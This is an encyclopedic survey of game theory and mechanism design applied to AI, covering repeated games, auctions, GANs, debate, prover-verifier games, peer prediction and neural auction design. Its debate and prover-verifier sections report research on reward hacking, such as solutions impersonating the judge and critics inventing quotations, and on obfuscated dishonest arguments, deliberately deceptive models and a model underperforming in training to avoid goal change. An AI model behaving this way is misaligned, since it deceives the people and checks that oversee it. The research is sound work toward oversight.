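# Game theory and mechanism design for AI agents and generative models

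## Games, mechanisms and learning agents: the ideas in place by 2015

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Mechanism design works backwards with the same mathematics. It starts from a desired result, such as an efficient sale, and is used to find rules under which self-interested participants will produce it. Economists developed both subjects during the twentieth century with people, firms and governments in mind. Computer scientists then applied them to software that bids, trades and shares resources, and later to neural networks, which are programs that learn their behaviour from data.

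In this literature, an agent is a system that chooses actions toward a goal. Its principal is the person or organization that it acts for or that sets its rules. When a company uses a program to bid for advertising space, the company is a principal and the program is its agent. The website that runs the sale is also a principal, because it sets the rules for all the bidding programs.

### One game, played once and played again

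Each player in a game has a strategy, which is a full plan of what to do in every situation the game can reach. Once all the players have picked their strategies, the game has an outcome, and each player's payoff is a number for how good that outcome is for that player. Payoffs need not be money or selfish, so even a charity has them.

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell below is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

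| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting gives Row more in both cases, so it is a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the others do. Column faces the same payoffs, so two players who follow their own interest get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does.

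Mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. A player who alone switches to cooperating lowers its payoff from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because a player who alone switches to defecting raises its payoff from 3 to 5. Many games have equilibria but no dominant strategy, and many have more than one equilibrium. For example, when drivers choose a side of the road, everyone driving on the left and everyone driving on the right are both equilibria.

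According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the game goes back to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, who in 1950 had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The colleagues did not always defect, and Flood and Dresher took the game as a counterexample to the claim that Nash equilibria are the natural solutions of games. John Nash read a draft and replied with a few sentences that already contained most of what theorists now teach about repeated games. He objected that a hundred linked rounds are not the same game as one round.

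How players should act in a repeated game like this depends on whether they know which round is the last. If they do, both defect in that round, because defecting can have no later consequences. Their choices in the round before therefore can't affect the last one, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real people seldom play this way; in long games of fixed length, they cooperate until near the end.

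If the players never know that a round is the last, the reasoning has nowhere to begin. Theorists describe this case with a discount factor, a number δ between 0 and 1: a payoff one round away counts δ times as much as a payoff now, a payoff two rounds away δ² times as much, and so on. The same number can stand for the chance that another round will follow. Suppose both players use the harshest possible rule, to cooperate until anyone defects and then to defect for ever. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Discounted Repeated Games*, compare the two courses open to a player whose partner has cooperated so far:

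- Cooperating for ever brings 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ).
- Defecting now brings 5 once and then 1 in every later round, which adds up to 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. The numerator is the one-time gain from defecting, and the denominator is that gain plus what the player loses in each round of punishment. When Jackson and colleagues raise the lone defector's payoff from 5 to 10, the threshold rises to 7/9, so cooperation requires players who care more about the future. The threat of punishment is also credible, because once both players expect defection, defecting is each one's best reply.

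Repeating the game makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Constant defection remains an equilibrium however much the players value future rounds. A family of results known as the folk theorem shows that, if players are patient enough, there is an equilibrium with mutual cooperation in any fraction of the rounds, from none to all. The theory does not determine which equilibrium the players will reach. Tournaments between programs have not settled this either, because how well a strategy does depends on which others are entered. Tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move, won both of the political scientist Robert Axelrod's well-known contests around 1980. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it came fourteenth of fifty in the closest repeat of those contests, held in the mid-2000s.

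Cooperation between players can harm other people. The same arithmetic explains how two shops can cooperate by keeping prices high, overcharging their customers without making an agreement.

### Rules under which honesty pays

The prisoner's dilemma takes the payoffs as fixed, but a designer who may choose the rules can change the payoffs. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) dates mechanism design from work that the economist Leonid Hurwicz published in 1960. A mechanism, in his sense, is a rule that turns the messages participants send into an outcome, which often includes payments. Auctions, elections and tax schedules are all mechanisms.

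The designer's trouble is that the participants know things that the designer does not. A participant's private information, such as its preferences or its abilities, is its type. A bidder's type is what the item is worth to that bidder. Participants may report their types falsely, and they will if it pays. A mechanism is incentive compatible when each participant does best by reporting truthfully. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, writes the strongest version of the condition as an inequality that must hold for every participant i, every true type θᵢ, every false report θᵢ′ and every set of reports θ₋ᵢ from the others:

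uᵢ(F(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(F(θᵢ′, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ)

Here F is the rule that picks the outcome and uᵢ is the participant's payoff. The left side is the payoff from telling the truth and the right side is the payoff from lying, both evaluated using the participant's true type. Because the inequality holds whatever the others report, telling the truth is a dominant strategy. The weaker Bayesian version requires only that telling the truth gives the highest expected payoff, given the participant's beliefs about the others' types and assuming the others are truthful.

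The second-price auction meets the strong version. Each bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If Ann values a painting at 10, Ben at 7 and Cara at 4, and all three bid their true values, Ann wins, pays 7 and gains 3. She cannot do better, since a bid of 8 would win her the painting at the same price and a bid of 6 would lose it to Ben. Ben cannot do better either, because to win he would have to bid above 10 and pay 10 for something worth 7 to him.

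*Second-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (Brown University, 2025) gives a short proof that bidding one's true value is optimal in every case. Let v be a bidder's value and p the highest rival bid. The bidder's own bid determines only whether they win, and if they win they pay p. A bid of v wins when v is above p, so the bidder gains, and loses when v is below p, so the bidder avoids paying more than the item is worth to them. The bidder doesn't need to know anything about the rivals to bid this way.

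An ordinary sealed-bid auction, in which winners pay their own bids, lacks this property. *Economic Mechanism Design for Computerized Agents* (Varian, 1995) gives the example of a bidder with value 2 who wrongly believes that the only rival has value 1/2, and so bids just over 1/2. The rival's value is really 1, so the rival can win with a slightly higher bid, and the item then goes to the bidder who values it less. Sellers do not always like the second-price rule. Ann would have paid nothing if she had been the only bidder, and Varian recalls that New Zealand's government got poor results from selling radio spectrum this way because it had set no minimum price.

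The idea extends beyond the sale of one item. In the general form, which economists call the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, participants report how much they value each possible outcome. The mechanism picks the outcome with the highest total value, and each participant pays the loss that its presence causes to the others. In an example of Varian's, three identical units are for sale. One buyer values successive units at 10, 8 and 5, and the other at 9, 7 and 6. The best division gives two units to the first buyer and one to the second. Without the first buyer, the second would have had all three, worth 22, and now has one, worth 9. The first buyer therefore pays 13, and by the same calculation the second pays 5. Reporting true values is again a dominant strategy, and welfare, here the total of everyone's payoffs, is as high as it can be. When a group uses the method to pay for something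 shared, such as a bridge, the payments usually do not add up to the cost.

A seller can sometimes expect to earn more by lying in a negotiation than by being honest. Myerson (2007), in his Nobel lecture *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, describes an object worth either $0 or $80 to its seller and either $20 or $100 to the only buyer, with every combination equally likely. A mediator asks both for their values and, if the buyer's is higher, sets the price halfway between them. This gives a seller whose true value is $0 a reason to claim $80. An honest report earns $30 on average, since the price is equally likely to be $10 or $50. Claiming $80 earns $45 on average, since the seller loses the sale if the buyer's value is $20 but gets $90 if it is $100.

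Myerson then looks for the best plan that treats the two sides alike and keeps both honest. When exactly one side is eager to trade, that side now gets the whole gain, but the mediator lets the sale go ahead only five times in six. An eager seller now expects 33.33 from the truth and exactly as much from the lie. The price of honesty is that one time in twelve, overall, a sale that would have benefited the pair does not happen. (How two parties should split a gain when both values are in the open is a separate question, to which the Nash bargaining solution, the split that maximises the product of their gains, is the best-known answer.)

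The revelation principle let Myerson search only among plans in which participants report honestly. Under this principle, any outcome that participants reach in equilibrium under some mechanism is also an equilibrium outcome of an incentive-compatible mechanism that asks for their types. The proof builds the second mechanism from the first. For example, take a first-price sealed-bid auction with two bidders, each equally likely to value the item at anything from 0 to 10. In equilibrium, both bid half their value. Now replace it with an auction that asks each bidder for their value and enters half of it as their bid. If a bidder could gain by lying in the new auction, they could also have gained by bidding something other than half their value in the old one, which is impossible in equilibrium. The same construction works for any mechanism, even one in which participants bluff. Myerson's version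 covers hidden actions as well as hidden information. In it, a mediator collects reports and then recommends an action to each participant, and the plan must make it in participants' interest both to report honestly and to follow the recommendations.

This is a large saving for a designer, who no longer has to imagine every possible set of rules. It also rests on a good deal:

- The participants must be rational enough to play an equilibrium in the first place.
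- They must be able to state their types, and the designer must know what types are possible.
- The mediator must be trustworthy, which means carrying out the announced rule and keeping reports confidential. In Myerson's bargaining plan, an eager seller who learned that the buyer had admitted to being eager would expect about 67 from lying and 50 from the truth.

The principle also does not determine which equilibrium the participants will play. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out, a mechanism with a good equilibrium may have bad ones too. In 1977, Eric Maskin gave the first general account of when a designer can eliminate the bad equilibria.

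### Agents that learn

In reinforcement learning, a player learns its strategy by trying actions and receiving rewards. At each step it observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The training algorithm makes an action more likely when a higher total reward has followed it. A discount factor usually makes later rewards count for less, as in the repeated game. The result is a policy, a rule that maps observations to actions, which is a strategy in the game-theoretic sense.

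Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents this way in a shared environment, which creates a difficulty that a single learner does not face. In the simplest method, each learner treats the others as part of the environment. But the usual guarantees that learning will settle on a good policy hold only if the environment keeps responding to the same action in the same way, and it does not when the other learners are changing. Suppose a learner in the prisoner's dilemma has a partner that cooperates nine times in ten. Cooperating yields the learner 2.7 on average and defecting yields 4.6, so it shifts toward defecting. The partner's reward for cooperating then falls toward 0, so the partner shifts toward defecting too. Soon defecting yields only about 1. The learner's estimate of 4.6 was correct at first, but it became wrong because acting on it changed the partner's behavior.

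Language-model agents came later than the other ideas here. A large language model is a neural network that learns from vast amounts of text to continue a passage. To turn one into an agent, a developer writes a program that sends the model a description of the goal and the situation, reads an action from the reply, carries it out (for example, by placing a bid or running code) and adds the result to the next description. The agent's goal comes partly from its instructions and partly from its training, and the program may not contain a payoff. Researchers who want the agent to play a game must describe the payoffs in sentences. They must then test whether it plays as the theory predicts, and *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports mixed results.

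### Machina economicus

Critics have long complained that people do not calculate the way economic models require. In *Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence*, published in *Science*, the computer scientists David Parkes and Michael Wellman (2015) suggested that this complaint might lose much of its force when the participants are machines. They described AI research as an attempt to build a synthetic *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of neoclassical economics, and called the result *machina economicus*. They argued that normative economic theory, which concerns how rules ought to be designed for rational participants, may suit artificial agents better than it suits people. An economy of AIs might then run on rules quite unlike the ones people use.

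In 1995 Varian suggested that "hyper-rational" game theory might find its best use in software, but he saw a practical problem. A program that shops for its owner has to know the most the owner would pay, and a seller who learns that figure can charge exactly that. A mechanism in which truth is a dominant strategy reduces the problem, since an honest report does the owner no harm in that sale. It helps less with later sales, because records of past purchases also help a seller estimate what a buyer will pay. By 2015 search advertising worked somewhat as Varian had imagined. In *The unintended consequences of rationality*, a Harvard SEAS interview published with the paper, Parkes called the advertising systems of the day a working version of the revelation principle, in which advertisers state their budgets and goals and the search engine's algorithms do the rest.

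The thesis depends on two assumptions. The first, which Parkes and Wellman acknowledged, is that the agents are close to rational. They made their argument conditional on AI succeeding, or coming close enough for rational models to be useful. Parkes used poker as an example in the interview. Researchers had taken decades to essentially solve one restricted two-player form of the game, and he expected perfect rationality to stay out of reach in many complex settings. Agents that fall short may do so in distinctive ways, and *machina economicus* would then need its own economic theories.

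Mechanism design also assumes that someone can describe what the agents want. Every inequality in it compares one payoff with another, so the payoffs must be written down. Parkes observed that house buyers find it hard to tell even a human estate agent what they want. A machine could ask them to choose between pairs of houses, or infer their preferences from their everyday behaviour, though such inference assumes that people choose rationally on their own behalf. He also imagined a self-driving car told to reach the city as quickly as possible. Because that order describes the passenger's wishes poorly, the car might reason well and still run red lights, after weighing the time saved against the chance of getting caught.

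## Training one model against another, from 2014

In the work described so far, a designer chooses rules for agents that already exist. Researchers can also use a game to create an agent, by training two neural networks against each other and keeping the one they want.

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, used this method to make a network that produces new images resembling a collection of real ones. It is hard to write a formula for how realistic a picture of a face looks, so they had a second network supply the score. The generator, G, turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z). The discriminator, D, receives an image x and outputs the probability that it came from the real collection. Both networks play for the same quantity:

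V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E is an average, over real images x in the first term and over random inputs z in the second. V is high when the discriminator D assigns probabilities near 1 to real images and near 0 to generated ones. Training changes the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it, so one player's gain is the other's loss.

Suppose the generator stays fixed. The best discriminator then outputs

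D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

where p_data(x) and p_g(x) are the frequencies of x among real and generated images. If some kind of image makes up 3% of the real ones and 1% of the generated ones, the best output for it is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. The formula follows from the fact that x contributes p_data(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x)) to V. This sum is greatest where its slope, p_data(x)/D(x) − p_g(x)/(1 − D(x)), is zero.

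Against this discriminator, V equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart the two sets of frequencies are and is zero only when they match. The generator therefore does best by reproducing the frequencies of the real data exactly. The discriminator's best response is then to output ½ for everything, so V is log ½ + log ½ = −log 4, or about −1.39. This is a Nash equilibrium because the generator can't gain by changing its frequencies either, since they don't affect V when D is ½ everywhere.

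Goodfellow and colleagues proved that training reaches this equilibrium under two conditions. The discriminator must find its best reply after every change in the generator, and each change must adjust the frequencies p_g directly, by a small amount. Actual training meets neither condition. It adjusts the networks' weights, the numbers that determine what a network computes, and in the 2014 experiments the discriminator took only one step for each step of the generator. Early in training, the discriminator rejects generated images with near certainty, which leaves log(1 − D(G(z))) almost flat and gives the generator little guidance. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested training the generator to raise log D(G(z)) instead. They also warned that a generator trained for too long against an outdated discriminator can make the same image from many different inputs.

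### When gradient steps circle the equilibrium

A game with only two numbers is enough to show how training can miss an equilibrium. One player chooses x and wants xy to be small, and the other chooses y and wants xy to be large. The only equilibrium is x = 0, y = 0. Suppose both players learn as networks do, by taking a small step in the direction that improves their own payoff fastest. With a step size (or learning rate) of η, the rules are:

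- new x = x − ηy
- new y = y + ηx

The calculation starts at x = 1, y = 1 with η = 0.5. After the first step, x is 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and y is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. After the second step, x is 0.5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = −0.25 and y is 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.75. The "plain" columns below continue this calculation, and the "optimistic" columns use a rule described shortly.

| Step | Plain x, y | Distance from (0, 0) | Optimistic x, y | Distance from (0, 0) |
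|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1 | 1.41 | 1, 1 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 0.5, 1.5 | 1.58 | 0.5, 1.5 | 1.58 |
| 2 | −0.25, 1.75 | 1.77 | −0.5, 1.5 | 1.58 |
| 3 | −1.13, 1.63 | 1.98 | −1.25, 0.75 | 1.46 |
| 4 | −1.94, 1.06 | 2.21 | −1.25, −0.25 | 1.27 |

Under the plain rule, the players spiral outward. Every step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + η², so a smaller learning rate slows the spiral but doesn't stop it. According to the survey *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018), the average of the players' positions can still be an equilibrium in such games, but this is of little help to a developer who wants to use the latest version of a network.

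One remedy is to let one player learn faster than the other, for example by giving the discriminator several steps for each step of the generator. If the generator changes slowly enough, the discriminator stays close to its best reply, as the convergence proof requires. Different learning rates do not fix the xy game, because whenever x is above zero a larger y is better, so y has no best reply. Subtracting y²/2 from the y player's payoff gives it the best reply y = x. A slow x player then in effect minimizes x²/2, and its steps lead to zero.

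The other remedy changes the step to an optimistic update, which uses the latest gradient (the direction of fastest change) plus the difference between it and the previous one. The difference serves as a forecast of where the opponent is heading. In the xy game the new x is x − 2ηy + ηy′, where y′ is the previous y, and the new y is y + 2ηx − ηx′. In the table, this rule turns the players back toward zero by the third step. Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *Training GANs with Optimism*, proved that the players' final positions come close to equilibrium in bilinear games, in which the payoff is a sum of products like xy. *Interaction Matters* (2018) proved the stronger result that the distance to equilibrium shrinks exponentially. Neither proof covers deep networks, because their payoffs are not bilinear.

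### Debate before a weaker judge

Labeling data for a discriminator is easy because the trainer knows which images are real. For many questions people want to ask an AI system, nobody has a set of correct answers. Developers often train on people's comparisons of outputs instead, but this works poorly when people cannot tell which output is better. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game for such cases. Two models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, and each model is trained to win.

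In their example, one debater suggests Alaska for a holiday and the other suggests Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the line of argument that each side thinks strongest. Irving and colleagues based the proposal on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and said that only experiments could show whether it holds in a given setting.

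They supported the claim with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Suppose the number of steps the judge can compute grows only moderately (polynomially) with the length of the question. Working alone, the judge can answer questions in the class P. With one adviser, who offers a solution for the judge to check, the judge can answer those in NP, which includes large Sudoku puzzles. With two perfect debaters and a polynomial number of turns, the judge can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe PSPACE is far larger than NP.

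Counting primes shows how debate lets a weak judge settle a question that would take too long to check directly. There are six primes below 16. Suppose a debater claims there are seven and, when made to split the count, says four are below 8 and three are from 8 to 15. The opponent challenges the three, because only 11 and 13 are prime in that range. The debater then splits that count, and the opponent again picks the half with the false count. After four splits, they disagree only about whether a single number, say 15, is prime, and the judge only has to check that 15 is 3 × 5. For numbers below 2ⁿ, the debate takes n splits, while a direct count covers all 2ⁿ numbers.

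The only experiment in the 2018 paper used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw just six pixels of each image, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters competed to convince it.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The PSPACE result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, which the prime-counting opponent needs in order to always know which half contains the error. Without that power, a dishonest debater can split a false claim into many parts so that neither side can tell which part is false. Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020), after it had arisen in debates they ran.

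For example, a fast test can show that a large number is not prime even when no known method can find its factors. A dishonest debater says the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and asserts that each range contains none. Both debaters know that one of these assertions is false, but the honest one loses because it can't say which.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed a debate that an honest side can win with limited computing power, but the debaters must write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, this written argument can be too long to produce even when the AI's own computation is short.

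*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) again splits claims but changes the opponent's task. The prover divides its claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives each one a probability of being true instead of having to find a false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and bets that the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and at the last level human judgement settles the bet.

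Suppose the prover has hidden one false subclaim among ten, and neither side knows which one it is. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1, and after another round of hiding it is off by about 0.01. Because the prover's reward depends on the size of the error, the prover gets almost no reward for an argument whose flaw neither side can find.

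Low probabilities could also lead the protocol to reject a true claim, so an honest prover needs an argument that still holds when each part is slightly doubtful. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. Take the claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. If two-thirds of them did, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to reverse the majority, and ρ is 4. If 50 out of 99 did, one error is enough, and ρ is 50. The protocol rejects a true claim that has no stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the paper in July 2026 because an earlier definition of stability had made the main theorem wrong.

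The guarantee has other limits. It holds on average over many questions, and the honest estimator may need a different strategy for each dishonest prover. The computation required also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per step. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removed the first two limits with a simpler game. The opponent may win at once by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, it picks a subclaim at random, with suitable probabilities, and the debate continues there. If the prover says that two-thirds of the studies favour the drug when at most half do, at least a quarter of the studies it counts as favourable are false entries, so picking one of those studies at random finds a false entry at least one time in four. With three levels of splitting, the chance is at least 1 in 64, and repeating the debate enough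 times makes detection nearly certain.

Honesty is a dominant strategy for both sides in this game on every question. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that only returns verdicts. Extending a protocol to claims that lack stable arguments would therefore require some knowledge of how human judgements are structured.

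Even a sound debate protocol gives no guarantee about a debater that does not try to win. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl and colleagues (2025) argue that debate training could cap the share of a model's outputs that are misaligned, provided the model does not deliberately underperform during training. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, raises a related problem. Economic models usually take a player's goals as given, but training changes a model's goals, and a model aware of this might play in a way that avoids the change.

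### Debate in experiments

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested debate as a training method in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the model's reward was the judge's verdict on its solution. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, whose reward was one minus the solver's reward.

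The baseline soon showed reward hacking, meaning the model learned to score well without being right. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Before a third of the training was over, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. With a critic in the game, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% for the baseline, and did not collapse afterwards. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that result. The stability probably matters more than the small two-point gain at the peak, because a developer without the correct answers cannot tell when to stop training.

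Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep the two-player training steady. They also matched solvers and critics from different stages of training against each other and saw no clear cycling. Balancing the game also required a word limit, because without one the critic won almost every time by writing at length, which the judge favoured. When they weakened the judge, the critic began inventing quotations, though letting the solver reply made the verdicts more accurate. They report that a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues also found rising accuracy, but that its critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. Both studies used mathematics, where a false step is easier to expose than a bad value judgement.

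People may make better judges than weak models do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 judgements from people on little-known scientific and technical topics, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. They arranged for about half the judges to start from a false belief. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A conversation with a single adviser, who argued for one answer whether or not it was right, changed accuracy little, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

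The results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. This may be partly because, without training, debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*).

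### Provers and verifiers

A related game rewards a model for solutions that a weaker model can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, built it at OpenAI after noticing that ordinary training made solutions harder to check. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems, its solutions became so odd that people with 45 seconds to check each one made more mistakes.

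They trained one large model in two roles. The "helpful" prover was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced a small verifier, and the "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that convinced it. In each round they trained a verifier on solutions from all the earlier provers, using the known answers, and then trained the provers against it. In theory, if the verifier commits first, then at equilibrium the helpful prover's solutions are all correct and the verifier accepts them, and no prover can convince it to accept an incorrect one.

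The sneaky prover took longer and longer to find convincing errors. People checked the helpful prover's final solutions about as well as the original model's, and more of the helpful prover's solutions were correct. The method worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training was unstable, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. The helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, while the model trained only for correctness solved 80%. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss of accuracy in exchange for readability a legibility tax.

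To avoid this tax, Kim and Lee (2026, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*) first trained a solver only for correctness. They then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions in a form the verifier could check, with a penalty for changing the answer. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and the translated solutions were right on 56.9%. Their version of the older game reached only 22.3%. These were small, old models, and the older game may have done badly partly because its prover had no room to reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee ran no tests with people, so we don't know whether the translations are easier for a person to check.

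### Paying reports by how well they predict one another

Prover-verifier training needs problems with known answers, and debate needs a judge whose verdicts carry some information about the truth. Peer prediction, which economists proposed in 2005 for collecting honest feedback from people, is meant for cases where nobody can check a report at all. It pays each participant according to how much their report helps to predict someone else's. An expert states the probability of another participant's report before and after seeing yours, and your score is

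log P(their report, given yours) − log P(their report)

Suppose two diners visit a restaurant that each is equally likely to like or dislike, and they agree 80% of the time. If one liked it and says so, the expert raises the probability that the other will report liking it from 0.5 to 0.8. With natural logarithms, the first diner's expected score is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. If the first diner lies, the expert lowers the probability to 0.2 instead, and the expected score is about −0.64. Each diner therefore does best by being honest if the other is honest, so honesty is an equilibrium, but it is not a dominant strategy.

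There are other equilibria. If both diners always say "good" and the expert knows it, the expert predicts "good" with certainty before and after every report, and every score is log 1 − log 1 = 0. Neither diner can gain by changing alone, because the other's report stays the same. This uninformative agreement scores lower than honesty. Under a simpler scheme that gave 1 point for matching reports, it would score higher, getting 1 every time while honesty averaged only 0.8. But the formula favors honesty over this agreement only if the expert's forecasts reflect how participants actually report. An expert that still expected honest reports would score each "good" at log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47, and always saying "good" would then score higher than honesty.

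Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) applied the method to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. They proved that if all participants and experts start with the same beliefs about how answers are related, honest reporting is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium has a higher payoff. If their initial beliefs differ, the result holds approximately as long as there are many participants and experts.

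For the main training experiment, the researchers first made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model deceptive by training it on 50,000 false answers. A 135-million-parameter model then acted as the expert and scored answers from four copies of Llama, one of which was told to deceive. Training the deceptive model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones recovered most of its lost accuracy. This worked better than asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly. In separate tests of who was lying, direct judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than 100-fold.

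That is an impressive result for so weak a supervisor, but the experiment did not test the harder case, in which models drift over many rounds toward reports that merely predict each other. Qiu and colleagues calculated the scores only once, on a fixed set of answers. Their theorems do not cover collusion either. The score also cannot distinguish the truth from a mistake that all the participants share, which is a real possibility for models trained on much the same text.

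## Neural networks that design auctions and taxes, from 2017

The second-price auction gives an item to the bidder who values it most, but other rules can often bring the seller more revenue. In 1981 Roger Myerson worked out which truthful auction earns the most for a seller with one item. Economists have not solved the same problem for most sales of several items to several bidders, and since 2017 researchers have trained neural networks to search for good auctions for these sales. Others have used similar methods to look for tax schedules and rules for sharing money.

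### Where the theory stopped

Myerson assumed that bidders' values are independent and that the seller knows how likely each value is, though not the values themselves. Let F(v) be the chance that a bidder's value is below v, and let f(v) be the density of values at v. The auction converts each bid into a "virtual value":

v − (1 − F(v))/f(v)

The subtracted term reflects the revenue lost on higher-value bidders when the price is low enough to sell to a bidder with value v. If values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the virtual value is 2v − 1. A bidder who values the item at 0.4 then has a virtual value of −0.2, so selling to that bidder lowers expected revenue. The best auction sells to the bidder with the highest virtual value, as long as that virtual value is above zero. For these bidders, the best auction is a second-price auction with a minimum price of 0.5. With two bidders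 it earns 0.417 on average, compared with 0.333 without the minimum.

Now suppose the seller has two items and one buyer, whose value for each is again equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Selling the items separately at 0.5 each earns 0.5 on average. Selling them only as a pair, at about 0.82, earns 0.544. The best rule, which Manelli and Vincent found in 2006, gives a discount for buying both items, even though the buyer's values for them are independent. It charges 2/3 for either item or about 0.86 for both, and earns 0.549.

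The problem becomes much harder with a second bidder. *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design* (Jiang, Parkes and Wang, 2026) cites only one exact solution for truthful auctions with several items and several bidders, which Andrew Yao found in 2017 for two items when each value can be only one of two numbers. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), one reason for the difficulty is that the best mechanism may need lotteries and an enormous menu of options.

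In 2002 Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proposed having a computer find the best rule for each case, an approach called automated mechanism design. Their program listed every combination of values and solved for the best allocations and payments, with a constraint to rule out each possible lie. But with k possible values per item, n bidders and m items, there are k^(nm) combinations. Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, tried the method on two bidders and three items with only five levels per value. The program had about 100,000 variables and 4 million constraints and took 69 hours. Because the levels were so coarse, the resulting auction rewarded some lies and sometimes charged bidders more than their items were worth to them.

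### How RegretNet learns an auction

Dütting and colleagues first posted their alternative, RegretNet, in June 2017. It replaces the long list of cases with two neural networks that both receive all the bids:

- The allocation network gives each bidder a score for each item, with one extra score for leaving the item unsold. It converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
- The payment network outputs a fraction between 0 and 1 for each bidder. The bidder pays that fraction of the reported value of what the allocation network gives them, so an honest bidder never expects to lose money.

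If training aimed only at revenue, the payment network would charge everyone their full bid, and bidders would respond by bidding less. RegretNet therefore also measures regret, the most that a bidder could gain by lying:

rgtᵢ = E[ max over vᵢ′ of uᵢ(vᵢ; (vᵢ′, v₋ᵢ)) − uᵢ(vᵢ; (vᵢ, v₋ᵢ)) ]

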